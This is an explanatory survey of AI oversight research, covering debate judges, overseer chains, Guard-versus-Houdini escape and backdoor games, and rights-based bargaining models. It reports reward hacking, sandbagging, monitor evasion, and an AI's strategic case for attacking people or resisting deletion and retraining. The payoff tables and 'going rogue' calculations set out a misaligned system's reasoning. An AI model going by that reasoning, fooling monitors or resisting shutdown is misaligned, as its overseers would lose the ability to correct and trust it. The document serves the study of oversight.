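These proofs assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that an honest debater can find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how the second assumption can fail. A dishonest debater might split its argument into many parts so that exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. The paper proposes having the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the false one.

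Irving and colleagues also worried about the judge, because people tend to believe arguments that support what they already think, and some arguments may depend on ideas that no human judge could understand. In mathematics, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one small inference, which a judge can check without knowing what all the terms mean. Informal arguments often can't be broken down this way.

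Experiments with human judges have had modest success. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people in which AI debaters argued about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. The judges did badly at first because about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Since they were choosing between two statements, their accuracy after the debate was still only a little better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure, might help, as it raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% in the experiments.

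Weaker AI judges had mixed results. In one test GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest a reason for such differences. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems, and debate helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that a judge too weak to check an objection will gain little from hearing it.

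A weak judge is a bigger problem during training, because a model can learn what that judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for answers that a weaker AI judge accepted. The model learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against those answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. With the critic, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

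Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge. The model learned to fool it sooner, although an extra round of debate made up for much of the loss. The critic often bluffed the weaker judge, and in early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Debate can therefore let a judge oversee a somewhat stronger system, but a wider capability gap gives both debaters more ways to exploit the judge.

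### Chains of overseers

A developer might handle a wider capability gap in stages. People would oversee a system slightly more capable than themselves, and once they trusted it, they would use it to oversee a stronger one.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes two ways to build such a chain. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into easier parts and gives them to weaker AI systems. Developers then train a new system to do what the person and those helpers can do together, and use it as a helper on harder tasks. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and hope that it does better than the weaker model instead of copying its mistakes.

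Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely such oversight is to succeed. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The gap between two ratings predicts the weaker player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The weaker player's expected score is about 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

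Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then had the models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the oversight. They rated each model's skill in the two roles separately.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success at a general gap of 400 |
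|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a secret killer | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading a debate | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a story told by another model | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

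The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a Guard that played at random in the other games would almost never win. The rates are predictions from lines fitted to the results, and they already assume the best number of stages. They fall further as the gap widens.

The fitted relation between general ability and skill at a game has up to three parts. A model below some threshold cannot really play, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above the threshold, skill rises linearly with general ability. Skill stops rising once a model plays as well as possible, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

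The slope of the line determines how much a gap in general ability affects the odds. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each extra point of general ability adds half a point of skill in either role. A Houdini that is 400 points ahead in general ability is then 200 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins about 24% of the time. If each point adds two points of skill instead, the Houdini is 800 points ahead in the game and the Guard wins only 1% of the time.

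### When a chain helps

Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. The next table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a system 800 points above the best trusted overseer, assuming each point of general ability adds one point of skill. In the middle column, overseeing is as hard as escaping. In the last, it is easier, so a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability.

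| Number of stages | Chance that all succeed, no advantage | Chance that all succeed, 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 65% |

A chain of overseers helps a great deal when the task favours the overseer, but makes things worse when it doesn't, because the overseer is then weaker at every stage. The developer would then do better to change the task, for instance by asking for work that comes with a proof.

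Even the best chain in the table fails about a third of the time. Engels and colleagues point out that small risks also add up if a developer has to keep overseeing new systems. With a 1% chance of permanent failure each month, control would be more likely than not to fail within six years.

### Why the games may mislead

These percentages don't measure the odds of controlling a superintelligence. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, so the games don't show how a system with hidden aims of its own would behave. In Wargames, a Houdini only had to persuade the narrator that it had escaped, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

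Even the slopes are hard to interpret. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their planted flaws worked, not because they hid the flaws better. In Wargames, most models tried similar strategies, which may explain why the more capable ones escaped no more often. A superintelligence might find a strategy that none of them considered, and the escape rate would then rise with capability.

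The calculations also treat the stages of a chain as independent. In practice, one overseer could pass a mistake on to the next. On the other hand, a real developer could use several kinds of oversight at once, while each game tests only one.

Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with newer models, but later studies suggest general ability is a poor predictor of skill at oversight. Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's problem-solving ability did not predict whether debate would help it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no clear link between nine models' general ability and how much they missed as monitors, though a sample that small could reveal only a strong link. Those models did far better once the researchers told them what to compare, but people overseeing a superintelligence might not know what to tell their monitors to look for.

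### Measuring the system's abilities

A developer has to decide how much access to give a system and how closely to watch it, and both decisions depend on what the system can do. A developer that overestimates the system's abilities loses some useful work, but one that underestimates them may have safeguards that are too weak and won't be able to tell from the test results.

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its overseers are 400 points better at catching sabotage than the system is at hiding it. The overseers should then win about 91% of the time. If the tests underestimate the system by 400 points, the two sides are evenly matched. If they underestimate it by 800, the overseers win about 9% of the time.

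Capability measurements can be too low simply because they are old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, by July, safeguards designed for the best model in January would have to work on a model that scored almost 70% higher in those areas.

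A system might also deliberately do badly on a test. UK AISI tried ten methods of detecting this. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*, two kinds of extra training failed to bring out the abilities the models were hiding. The researchers had trained these models to underperform, so the results may not carry over to a system that started underperforming on its own.

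In May 2026, UK AISI judged that oversight methods largely worked on the AI systems of the time, but depended on conditions that might not last, such as models reasoning in readable text and having limited ability to game tests. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system were weakening.

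Developers can allow for this uncertainty by leaving a wide safety margin and testing again whenever a system improves. They should also measure the specific abilities each safeguard has to withstand, since a system could be much better at persuasion or hacking than its general score suggests. Carlsmith suggests testing a dangerous plan in parts. If an escape would take five steps, a team could attempt each step separately, without ever being able to complete the escape.

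### Can AI helpers keep oversight from falling behind?

People can use AI systems to help with oversight, and those systems will improve too. If each generation of trusted systems helps to oversee the next, the capability gap between the overseers and the system they oversee could stay small, even as the AI systems on both sides become far more capable than humans.

AI reviewers could also relieve the shortage of human attention. Carlsmith thinks slow, expensive oversight is a less fundamental problem than strategies that people cannot recognise. A developer with trustworthy AI reviewers could check more work, and do it faster, by buying more computing power.

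Automated research would speed up work on capabilities as well as on oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) concludes that this automation could narrow or widen the gap between the oversight developers need and the oversight they achieve.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models this as a race in which a fixed share of the research effort goes to oversight. The result depends on how much progress each extra unit of effort brings and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. A developer could devote a large share of its effort to oversight and still fall behind, so it would need to measure its progress as well as its effort.

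These methods remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also reported no known research on how people could oversee the huge volume of code and experiments that automated researchers would produce.

The main objection is still that the helpers must be trustworthy and not collude with the system they oversee. But even honest helpers might make the same mistakes. Suppose one helper misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of dangerous actions will get past both. If the second helper misses everything the first one misses, 10% will get past both, the same as with the first helper alone.

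Real models fall in between. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 between models' errors when they judged the same claims. At that level, about 5% of dangerous actions would get past both overseers. Using models from different families reduced the correlation but did not remove their shared blind spot. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so adding a second overseer may help less as people come to depend on it more.

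A chain of overseers could also hide an early failure. If an overseer missed a system's bad aims, that system would oversee the next one and might approve a successor that shared its aims. People would see only a series of successful checks. Developers therefore gain most from careful checks at the start of the chain, while people can still judge the work without relying on an AI system.

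## Could the attempt at control provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent?

Boxes, audits and off-switches do little harm to a system that shares its developer's aims, but a system with different aims has much more to lose, because retraining could erase those aims and shutdown would end its chance of achieving them. If such a system might be able to break free today but expects to lose that chance once its developer has examined it properly, it has a reason to act first. The developer can foresee this, which gives it a reason to disarm the system sooner.

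*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this argument as a game. The AI systems in it can reason strategically and have goals that partly conflict with people's. They have moderate power, meaning they might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a fight.

Under present law, a superintelligent system would be its developer's property. A company would rather run a system that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the second. The company would get the benefit, but much of the danger would fall on everyone else, because a system that resisted would expect the police and the government to side with the company.

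People and the superintelligent system can each attack the other or leave it alone. People attack the system if they shut it down, retrain it or control it totally, so much of what developers mean by control counts as an attack.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

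If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

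With these numbers, though, the AI would attack even people who sincerely promised to leave it alone, because it wants what they have. The attempt at control therefore doesn't provoke the attack, and giving it up would leave people with nothing.

An attempt at control could provoke a conflict if victory were worth less, for example if attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500. Each side would then prefer peace if it expected peace from the other, and would attack only out of fear. A clumsy attempt to disarm the system could start a fight that neither side wanted, and reassurance could prevent one. Salib and Goldstein mention this kind of game but choose the prisoner's dilemma, partly because it is the hardest to escape. Which game fits a real system depends on how much the system wants and how much it would lose by taking it.

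### Why promises are hard to believe

People could promise not to delete AI systems while still making them work. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, this gives people a payoff of 3,500 and the AI 1,500, which is more than the AI would get by rebelling. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. People also give up something whenever they keep the promise, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will.

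Similar doubts can lead states to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that rational states fight for two main reasons. They have private information about their own strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, and they cannot commit to a bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI systems. The systems' abilities are hard to measure and their internal workings are hard to interpret, and a sudden gain in capability could upset the balance of power behind a bargain.

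Salib and Goldstein give an example of how a bargain can work while power is balanced. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should accept any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. It could then expect 72% from fighting, so people could get at most 28% from any bargain it would accept. They would do better to fight now for their 40%. The AI might sincerely promise to settle for half, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon would have its own reason to fight now, since its chances are about to get worse.

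### Contracts instead of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Corporations already have these rights. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because the courts might not survive to enforce it, but courts could enforce ordinary bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver.

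Each bargain in the model earns each side only 3 points, but the two sides can keep trading unless one attacks, which ends trade for good. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

This result requires the parties to be more patient than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They say that parties who cared less about later bargains would usually just need to make more of them. But suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each bargain that trade will end for good. The expected total is then at most 3,000, however many bargains the parties plan, which is less than the 5,000 an attack is worth. Trade is worth more only if that chance is below 0.06%. The exact figures are arbitrary, but a system whose developer might replace it within months has little reason to count on thousands of future bargains unless the law protects it from replacement.

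The model also holds the prize for attacking at 5,000 even as trade makes both sides richer. In reality, the amount to seize would grow over time.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side has to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it can accept a risk of up to 83%. Salib and Goldstein suggest building this trust by granting AI systems rights while they are still weak. People could make weak systems work without pay, so paying them would show that the offer was sincere.

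Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people all need food, can be hurt and cannot double their abilities in a year, which may not be true of a superintelligent system. Heavy trade between the countries involved also did not prevent the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein cite as a possible case of fighting early to stop a rising rival.

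### What the bargain takes for granted

Salib and Goldstein's game requires an AI with lasting aims. A system that cares only about finishing today's task loses nothing if its developer retrains it tomorrow, and has no use for savings. A system that accepts correction also has no reason to strike first. The game therefore applies only after motivation control has at least partly failed. It also treats all AI systems as one player and all people as another, although a company, its rivals and its government might want very different things from the same system.

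People must also be able to make binding commitments. A parliament that grants AI systems property rights can repeal them, or tax away everything the systems earn. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote in many elections either, yet few governments tax them to ruin, because that would end a profitable relationship. Governments don't always see this, however. Salib and Goldstein themselves mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which damaged the country's trade by confiscating the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism.

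Developers would probably oppose the change, since they would build such a system largely to own what it produces. People would also lose some control. They would largely stop choosing what the system worked toward, and these rights would let it sue a developer that deliberately destroyed it. Salib and Goldstein would still not let AI systems copy themselves freely, keep their activities private or improve their own abilities without human oversight. Fines could also deter a system that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

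The bargain's most doubtful assumption is that a far stronger party would still find trade worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to do some of its less valuable work.

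Whether the attempt at control would provoke conflict depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it can pay people to maintain its servers and use every chip for mathematics. But if it is short of energy, people are competing with it for what it needs most, and it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

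Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking the other side's resources. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 units to the AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 10. The AI gains 3 by hiring the person and 10 by getting rid of them and using the land and energy itself.

The damage from a fight could still deter the AI from attacking. People might destroy chip factories they were about to lose, as retreating armies burn crops. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They argue that only an extraordinarily powerful AI would be in that position, and that even a superintelligence might not be. That may be true of the first superintelligence, but it becomes harder to rely on as the capability gap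 between AI and humans widens.

Rights could even increase the danger, because a system might use its earnings to reach that level of power. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights would then only have delayed a fight that was otherwise practically certain. But if developers had a fair chance of keeping control by other means, a fight was not practically certain, and letting a misaligned system build up wealth could create a threat they would otherwise have avoided.

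### Paying a system to cooperate

A developer can make offers to its own systems without waiting for the law to change. Carlsmith considers rewards that would make a system's best permitted option more attractive, such as computing power to use as it likes or amnesty for admitting to hidden aims. He sees five main difficulties with such offers.

The hardest problem to get around, which limits all incentive methods, is that a dominant system can simply take what people offer it. Carlsmith mostly responds by making his offers to weaker systems.

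The developer may also not know what the system wants, particularly if the system is hiding it. The developer can still offer things that are useful for almost any aim, or save a copy of the system and promise to reward it once researchers can read its motives. Making an offer can also help reveal what the system wants. If a system says it only wants to help its users but spends the computing time it was given on something bizarre, the developer has evidence that it has other aims.

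A dishonest system might also collect a reward for good behaviour and carry on scheming. Carlsmith suggests rewarding reports that people can check, such as evidence that another system is hiding its abilities. Some rewards give systems a reason to cooperate even if every system gets them. Legal protection, for instance, is worth more to a system if people are still running the courts.

Developers have difficulty making credible offers to a system because they control almost everything it sees. Researchers regularly test systems with invented situations, and some have made systems offers they did not intend to keep. Staged opportunities to misbehave may reveal a system's motives, but they also teach systems not to believe developers. A system could reasonably suspect that an honest offer was another test. To make their offers more credible, developers could keep a channel that they never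 use for deception, build a record of kept promises, and put evidence of their commitments in public records that would be hard to fake.

The last difficulty is how large the reward would have to be. In the earlier example of a system choosing whether to go rogue, the system valued power at 100 and its permitted option at 30. The next table shows how much a developer would have to add to the permitted option to keep the system from going rogue, with the other starting values unchanged.

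| Chance that going rogue succeeds | Reward needed if the system is sure of payment | Reward needed if it thinks payment is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | None |
| 70% | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 36 | 72 |
| 99% | about 49 | about 97 |

In the last row, a doubtful promise has to be worth almost as much to the system as the power it could seize. Whether the developer can offer that much depends on what the system wants. A small amount of computing power would satisfy some aims, but a system that always wants more might demand a large share of the world's resources. Other AI systems planning a takeover could also make competing offers for its help.

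The table also shows why deals work best before a system is superintelligent. An early system has a poor chance of seizing power, so a modest reward can be enough to get it to cooperate, and people can still check much of what it tells them. Credibility may be an exception, because a superintelligence would probably be better at recognising a sincere offer. But being sure of the reward doesn't help much if the system could get more by taking over.

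The system's own promises have to be credible too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists commitments not to sabotage alignment research among the things AI systems might bargain over, and suggests that tools for reading a model's internal workings could make commitments verifiable. Such a deal with an early system could be valuable even if it would never constrain a superintelligence, because an honest account of how the system came to have the wrong aims might help developers avoid the same mistake in its successor.

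Carlsmith is much more wary of threatening AI systems with punishment, for moral and practical reasons. A threat would also give a system that feared its developer another reason to strike first.

### Would a misaligned system leave people alone?

Some optimists think people would not need to offer anything, because powerful parties with different aims seldom destroy each other. People protect bees, which pollinate their crops, and swimmers avoid jellyfish without trying to exterminate them. Most people never think about plankton. Rival companies and even criminal gangs usually look for new customers instead of trying to destroy each other. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

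The optimists don't think greater ability changes this. A more capable system could destroy people more easily, but it could also avoid them more easily or find new ways to work with them. It could certainly communicate with people better than people can with other species. Ants could do useful work in very small spaces, but Katja Grace has argued that people don't trade with them largely because people cannot talk to them. People can at least negotiate with an AI.

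But making every option easier can change which one is best. Suppose an AI system could gain 30 units of resources by removing the people who hold them. Removing them would use up 50 units and avoiding them would use up 10, so the system would lose 20 overall by removing them and 10 by avoiding them, and it avoids them. If greater ability cuts the resources each option uses by 90%, removing them uses 5 units and leaves the system 25 better off, while avoiding them still loses it 1. Although the system has improved equally at both, removing people is now the better option because only that gains it their resources.

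Many of the optimists' examples also depend on the weaker party being able to retaliate or offer something hard to replace. Gangs avoid wars because their rivals retaliate, and bees are safe as long as nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate crops. A large enough difference in power could remove both protections.

A superintelligent system's indifference would offer people even less protection. Loggers have nothing against rainforest animals, but they destroy their habitat anyway. People mostly leave plankton alone because they have little use for the water plankton live in. But people live among the land, energy and factories that a system with ambitious goals would probably seek first.

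The number of peaceful relationships in nature is therefore little evidence of how likely peace would be between people and a superintelligent system. The argument is still a reason not to assume that every misaligned system would want to subjugate people. A system with modest aims, or one that could get what it wanted far from anyone, might well leave them alone, but developers would still have to know which kind of system they had built.

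### If the system had moral status

So far, a system's interests have mattered here only because they affect what it does to people. If the system had moral status, meaning that its treatment mattered for its own sake, developers would need to justify some kinds of control even if that control worked perfectly.

Chin and colleagues describe two philosophers' views on controlling AI. Nyholm argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but controlling another, as a slaveholder does, is not, so some forms of control over AI might also be wrong. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI remains desirable. The two positions are compatible if some forms of control are much harder to justify than others. For example, stopping a system from reaching a weapons laboratory restricts it far less than rewriting everything it cares about.

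Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, or only desires that others can frustrate, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Salib and Goldstein think waiting for an answer would be a mistake. Their case for letting AI systems make contracts and own property depends only on how a system behaves, and a system with those rights could pursue whatever turned out to be good for it.

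Moral status would still change the argument. A developer that rewards only cooperative systems may be acting prudently, but as Carlsmith points out, moral concern would extend to uncooperative ones too. Deleting a system might be a serious harm, which would favour storing it instead. Denying it privacy or the freedom to copy itself would also need a moral justification, although the case against such restrictions would be weaker if the system didn't care about them.

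None of this would make a dangerous system safe to release. Governments quarantine people who have done nothing wrong but carry an infectious disease, and they owe those people decent treatment. A developer could have similar duties to a system it had good reason to confine. The developer would also have a stronger reason not to create such a system, since it might have to imprison what it made.

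## Could people lose control of a system that obeys?

People could lose control of a superintelligence even if it followed every instruction, accepted every correction and switched itself off when told to. They might not understand enough to give it useful orders or to know when to stop it, or they might depend on it too much to switch it off. The person giving the orders might also use the system against everyone else.

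### The slow chief executive

*Control Inversion* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, compares people in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of a rapidly growing company. While the staff work a 40-hour week, the chief executive experiences 48 minutes. An eight-hour sleep takes up 400 hours of company time, or ten working weeks.

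Suppose one decision an hour needs the chief executive's approval. An ordinary chief executive gets eight in a working day and can spend an hour on each. One who works 50 times slower than the company gets 400, which leaves 72 seconds for each, and finds another 400 waiting after a night's sleep.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells what happens next in the newsletter *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). The staff mean well, but they cannot wait weeks for an answer, so they work around the chief executive and move as many decisions as possible to themselves. They can do this without disobeying anyone. They might ask for permission to sign small contracts on their own, then for a higher limit, and the chief executive would agree each time because the delays were driving customers away. Clark calls the argument "quite persuasive".

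Aguirre holds that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. The slow chief executive keeps the formal power to do the last four but, without understanding the company, cannot tell when to use that power.

Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not keep this kind of control over a superintelligence:

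- Control is adversarial, and people would be up against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are.
- Even if the system were perfectly aligned, it would differ from people so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless.
- Competition, economic pressure to delegate and the possibility that systems will spread on their own all undermine safeguards.

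If a system obeys, there is no longer the contest described in the first argument, but the other two arguments still apply. Aguirre accepts that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems and gradually expanding their abilities, but thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

### Why delegation works in ordinary firms

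People often delegate to faster and better-informed agents without losing control of them. Shareholders may meet once a year and know little about the business, yet they can still replace the directors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegating to AI does not by itself disempower people who keep effective decision rights, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

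Shareholders can control managers through annual meetings partly because auditors work at the same speed as the managers they check, and other managers are available if the present ones fail. A company can also usually recover from one bad year. A system that worked 50 times as fast as the managers would do 50 years' work between meetings, and much more of it might be impossible to undo.

Whether people lose control by delegating depends less on how fast the system works than on how much irreversible change can happen between reviews. A developer can let the system work at full speed on anything people can undo and make it wait for review before doing anything they can't. For example, it could design 10,000 drugs overnight, but people would choose which ones to test on patients. This becomes harder if irreversible decisions are very common, or if people can't recognise them. For instance,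 a series of small purchases may leave a country with only one supplier of medicines without anyone noticing.

A chief executive may also have a good reason to stop overriding the system. Suppose each decision has two options, and the system picks the better one 99% of the time and the chief executive 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 10.8% of decisions, made up of 9.9% where the system is right and 0.9% where the chief executive is. Overriding the system would therefore make things worse in eleven of every twelve disagreements. A chief executive who wanted the best results would approve everything, and after a few years would probably have become a worse judge.

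This calculation assumes that the system and its owner are trying to answer the same question. A system may know far better than its owner how to build a hospital without knowing whether the owner would prefer a hospital or a school. People could choose the goals and let the system work out how to achieve them, as a patient does with a surgeon. The patient doesn't need to understand the operation to decide whether walking without pain is worth a month in bed.

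Hendrycks and colleagues propose to protect that kind of choice by giving AI systems duties like those of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness about their actions, and getting informed consent for important decisions. They would also give operators forecasting tools, so that people could see a decision's likely effects before agreeing to it.

These measures would work best when people can understand the outcomes, even if they can't follow the method. But a superintelligence might offer a choice between two ways of reorganising an economy whose effects no person could understand. People would then have to rely on the system's own summary to decide whether to consent. Even if the summary were honest, what it left out could determine their choice, and a summary short enough to read quickly would have to leave something out.

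### A switch that costs too much to use

Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) described how this could happen if selfish AI agents worked their way into power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives, which would make the agents harder to deactivate. A system can also become indispensable without a selfish motive, when customers buy a good service and close down whatever they used before.

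Suppose the switch works perfectly and the system would never interfere with it. Let *C* be the damage done by switching the system off, *H* the damage this would prevent if the system has gone wrong, and *q* the chance that it has. Switching it off does more good than harm only if

*q* × *H* > *C*

The table sets *H* at 1,000 and varies what people would lose by switching the system off.

| What the system does | Damage from switching it off | How likely a fault must be before people should switch it off |
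|---|---|---|
| Helps in offices | 1 | More than 0.1% |
| Runs payments, with a slow backup | 50 | More than 5% |
| Runs payments, power and hospitals, with partial backups | 500 | More than 50% |
| Runs all of these, with no backup | 1,000 or more | Even certainty is not enough |

Early evidence of a fault is usually ambiguous. A suspicious pattern in a system's records might mean a 5% or 10% chance that something is badly wrong. That is ample reason to switch off an office assistant, but not a system that hospitals depend on. People would be right to hesitate before shutting down the hospitals' system, and it could go on doing harm while they did. They would still have the right to stop it, but shutting it down would do more damage than the fault.

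Unlike the system's intelligence, *C* is largely up to people. They can keep trained staff and manual equipment, divide a service between unrelated systems, or make it possible to switch off one region at a time. A developer could also keep last year's model ready to take over. If the current model had to be switched off, people would lose a year's improvements instead of the whole service, provided the older model didn't share the fault.

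Many hospitals already keep emergency generators that they hope never to use. But backups cost money every year, so a company without them can charge less. Staff who never run a service by hand also forget how. A backup that exists only on paper does not lower *C*, so regulators could require regular drills in which people switch the system off.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Institutions can also grow less dependent on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose its influence this way even without a hostile AI system or a sudden advance in AI.

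The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they depend on human participation. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and businesses make what those workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and fairly content. People create culture and pass it on, so ideas that ruin their followers are at a disadvantage.

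If AI systems can do all of this more cheaply, the institutions can keep working while their reasons to serve people weaken. Losses in one area then make losses in another more likely. People who earn less have less money to spend on influencing politics, and a government that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes.

People might even get richer while this happens. Suppose they account for 90 of the economy's 100 units of spending today. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, and their spending doubles to 180. They can buy twice as much if prices stay the same, but their share of spending has fallen from 90% to 18%. Businesses would have more reason to serve the buyers responsible for the other 82%, who might be AI-run companies buying from each other. If people and those companies wanted the same land or electricity, the companies could outbid the people.

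The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. In the ordinary sense of these words, dominated people are subject to someone else's will, incapacitated people can no longer do things for themselves, and disenfranchised people have no say in what happens. The people in the example might be disenfranchised without being dominated, since nobody has to give them orders. They might also be able to do more than ever with their own time. If they had forgotten how to grow food or run a hospital without AI, they would be incapacitated too, and would find it much harder to regain a say.

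Obedient systems have owners. If most people held shares in the companies that spend the other 82%, most people could decide how to use the profits. The argument therefore needs another premise to apply to obedient systems. Perhaps the owners leave so much to their systems that they become slow chief executives, with power they no longer know how to use. Or perhaps only a few people own the systems, in which case the rest of humanity has lost influence to other humans and not to AI.

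Governments also look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. This is somewhat reassuring, but pensioners can vote in a state that still depends on the population as a whole, and they have working relatives who expect to grow old. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing people much. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast one of the pressures that support them. However, even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

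*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, which is that gradual accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could shrink the market for AI products, or bring in a government that restricted them. Either would slow the process while people could still reverse it.

Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *Gradual Disempowerment* plausibly explains how people could lose influence, but showing that they couldn't regain it takes a further argument. Dependence is part of that argument, because people who need AI systems to get food can't easily threaten to stop using them. But people who saw the loss coming could act earlier, and obedient systems would tell them about it if asked. Their main obstacle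 would be competition, since a company or country that refused to delegate to AI systems would fall behind the others.

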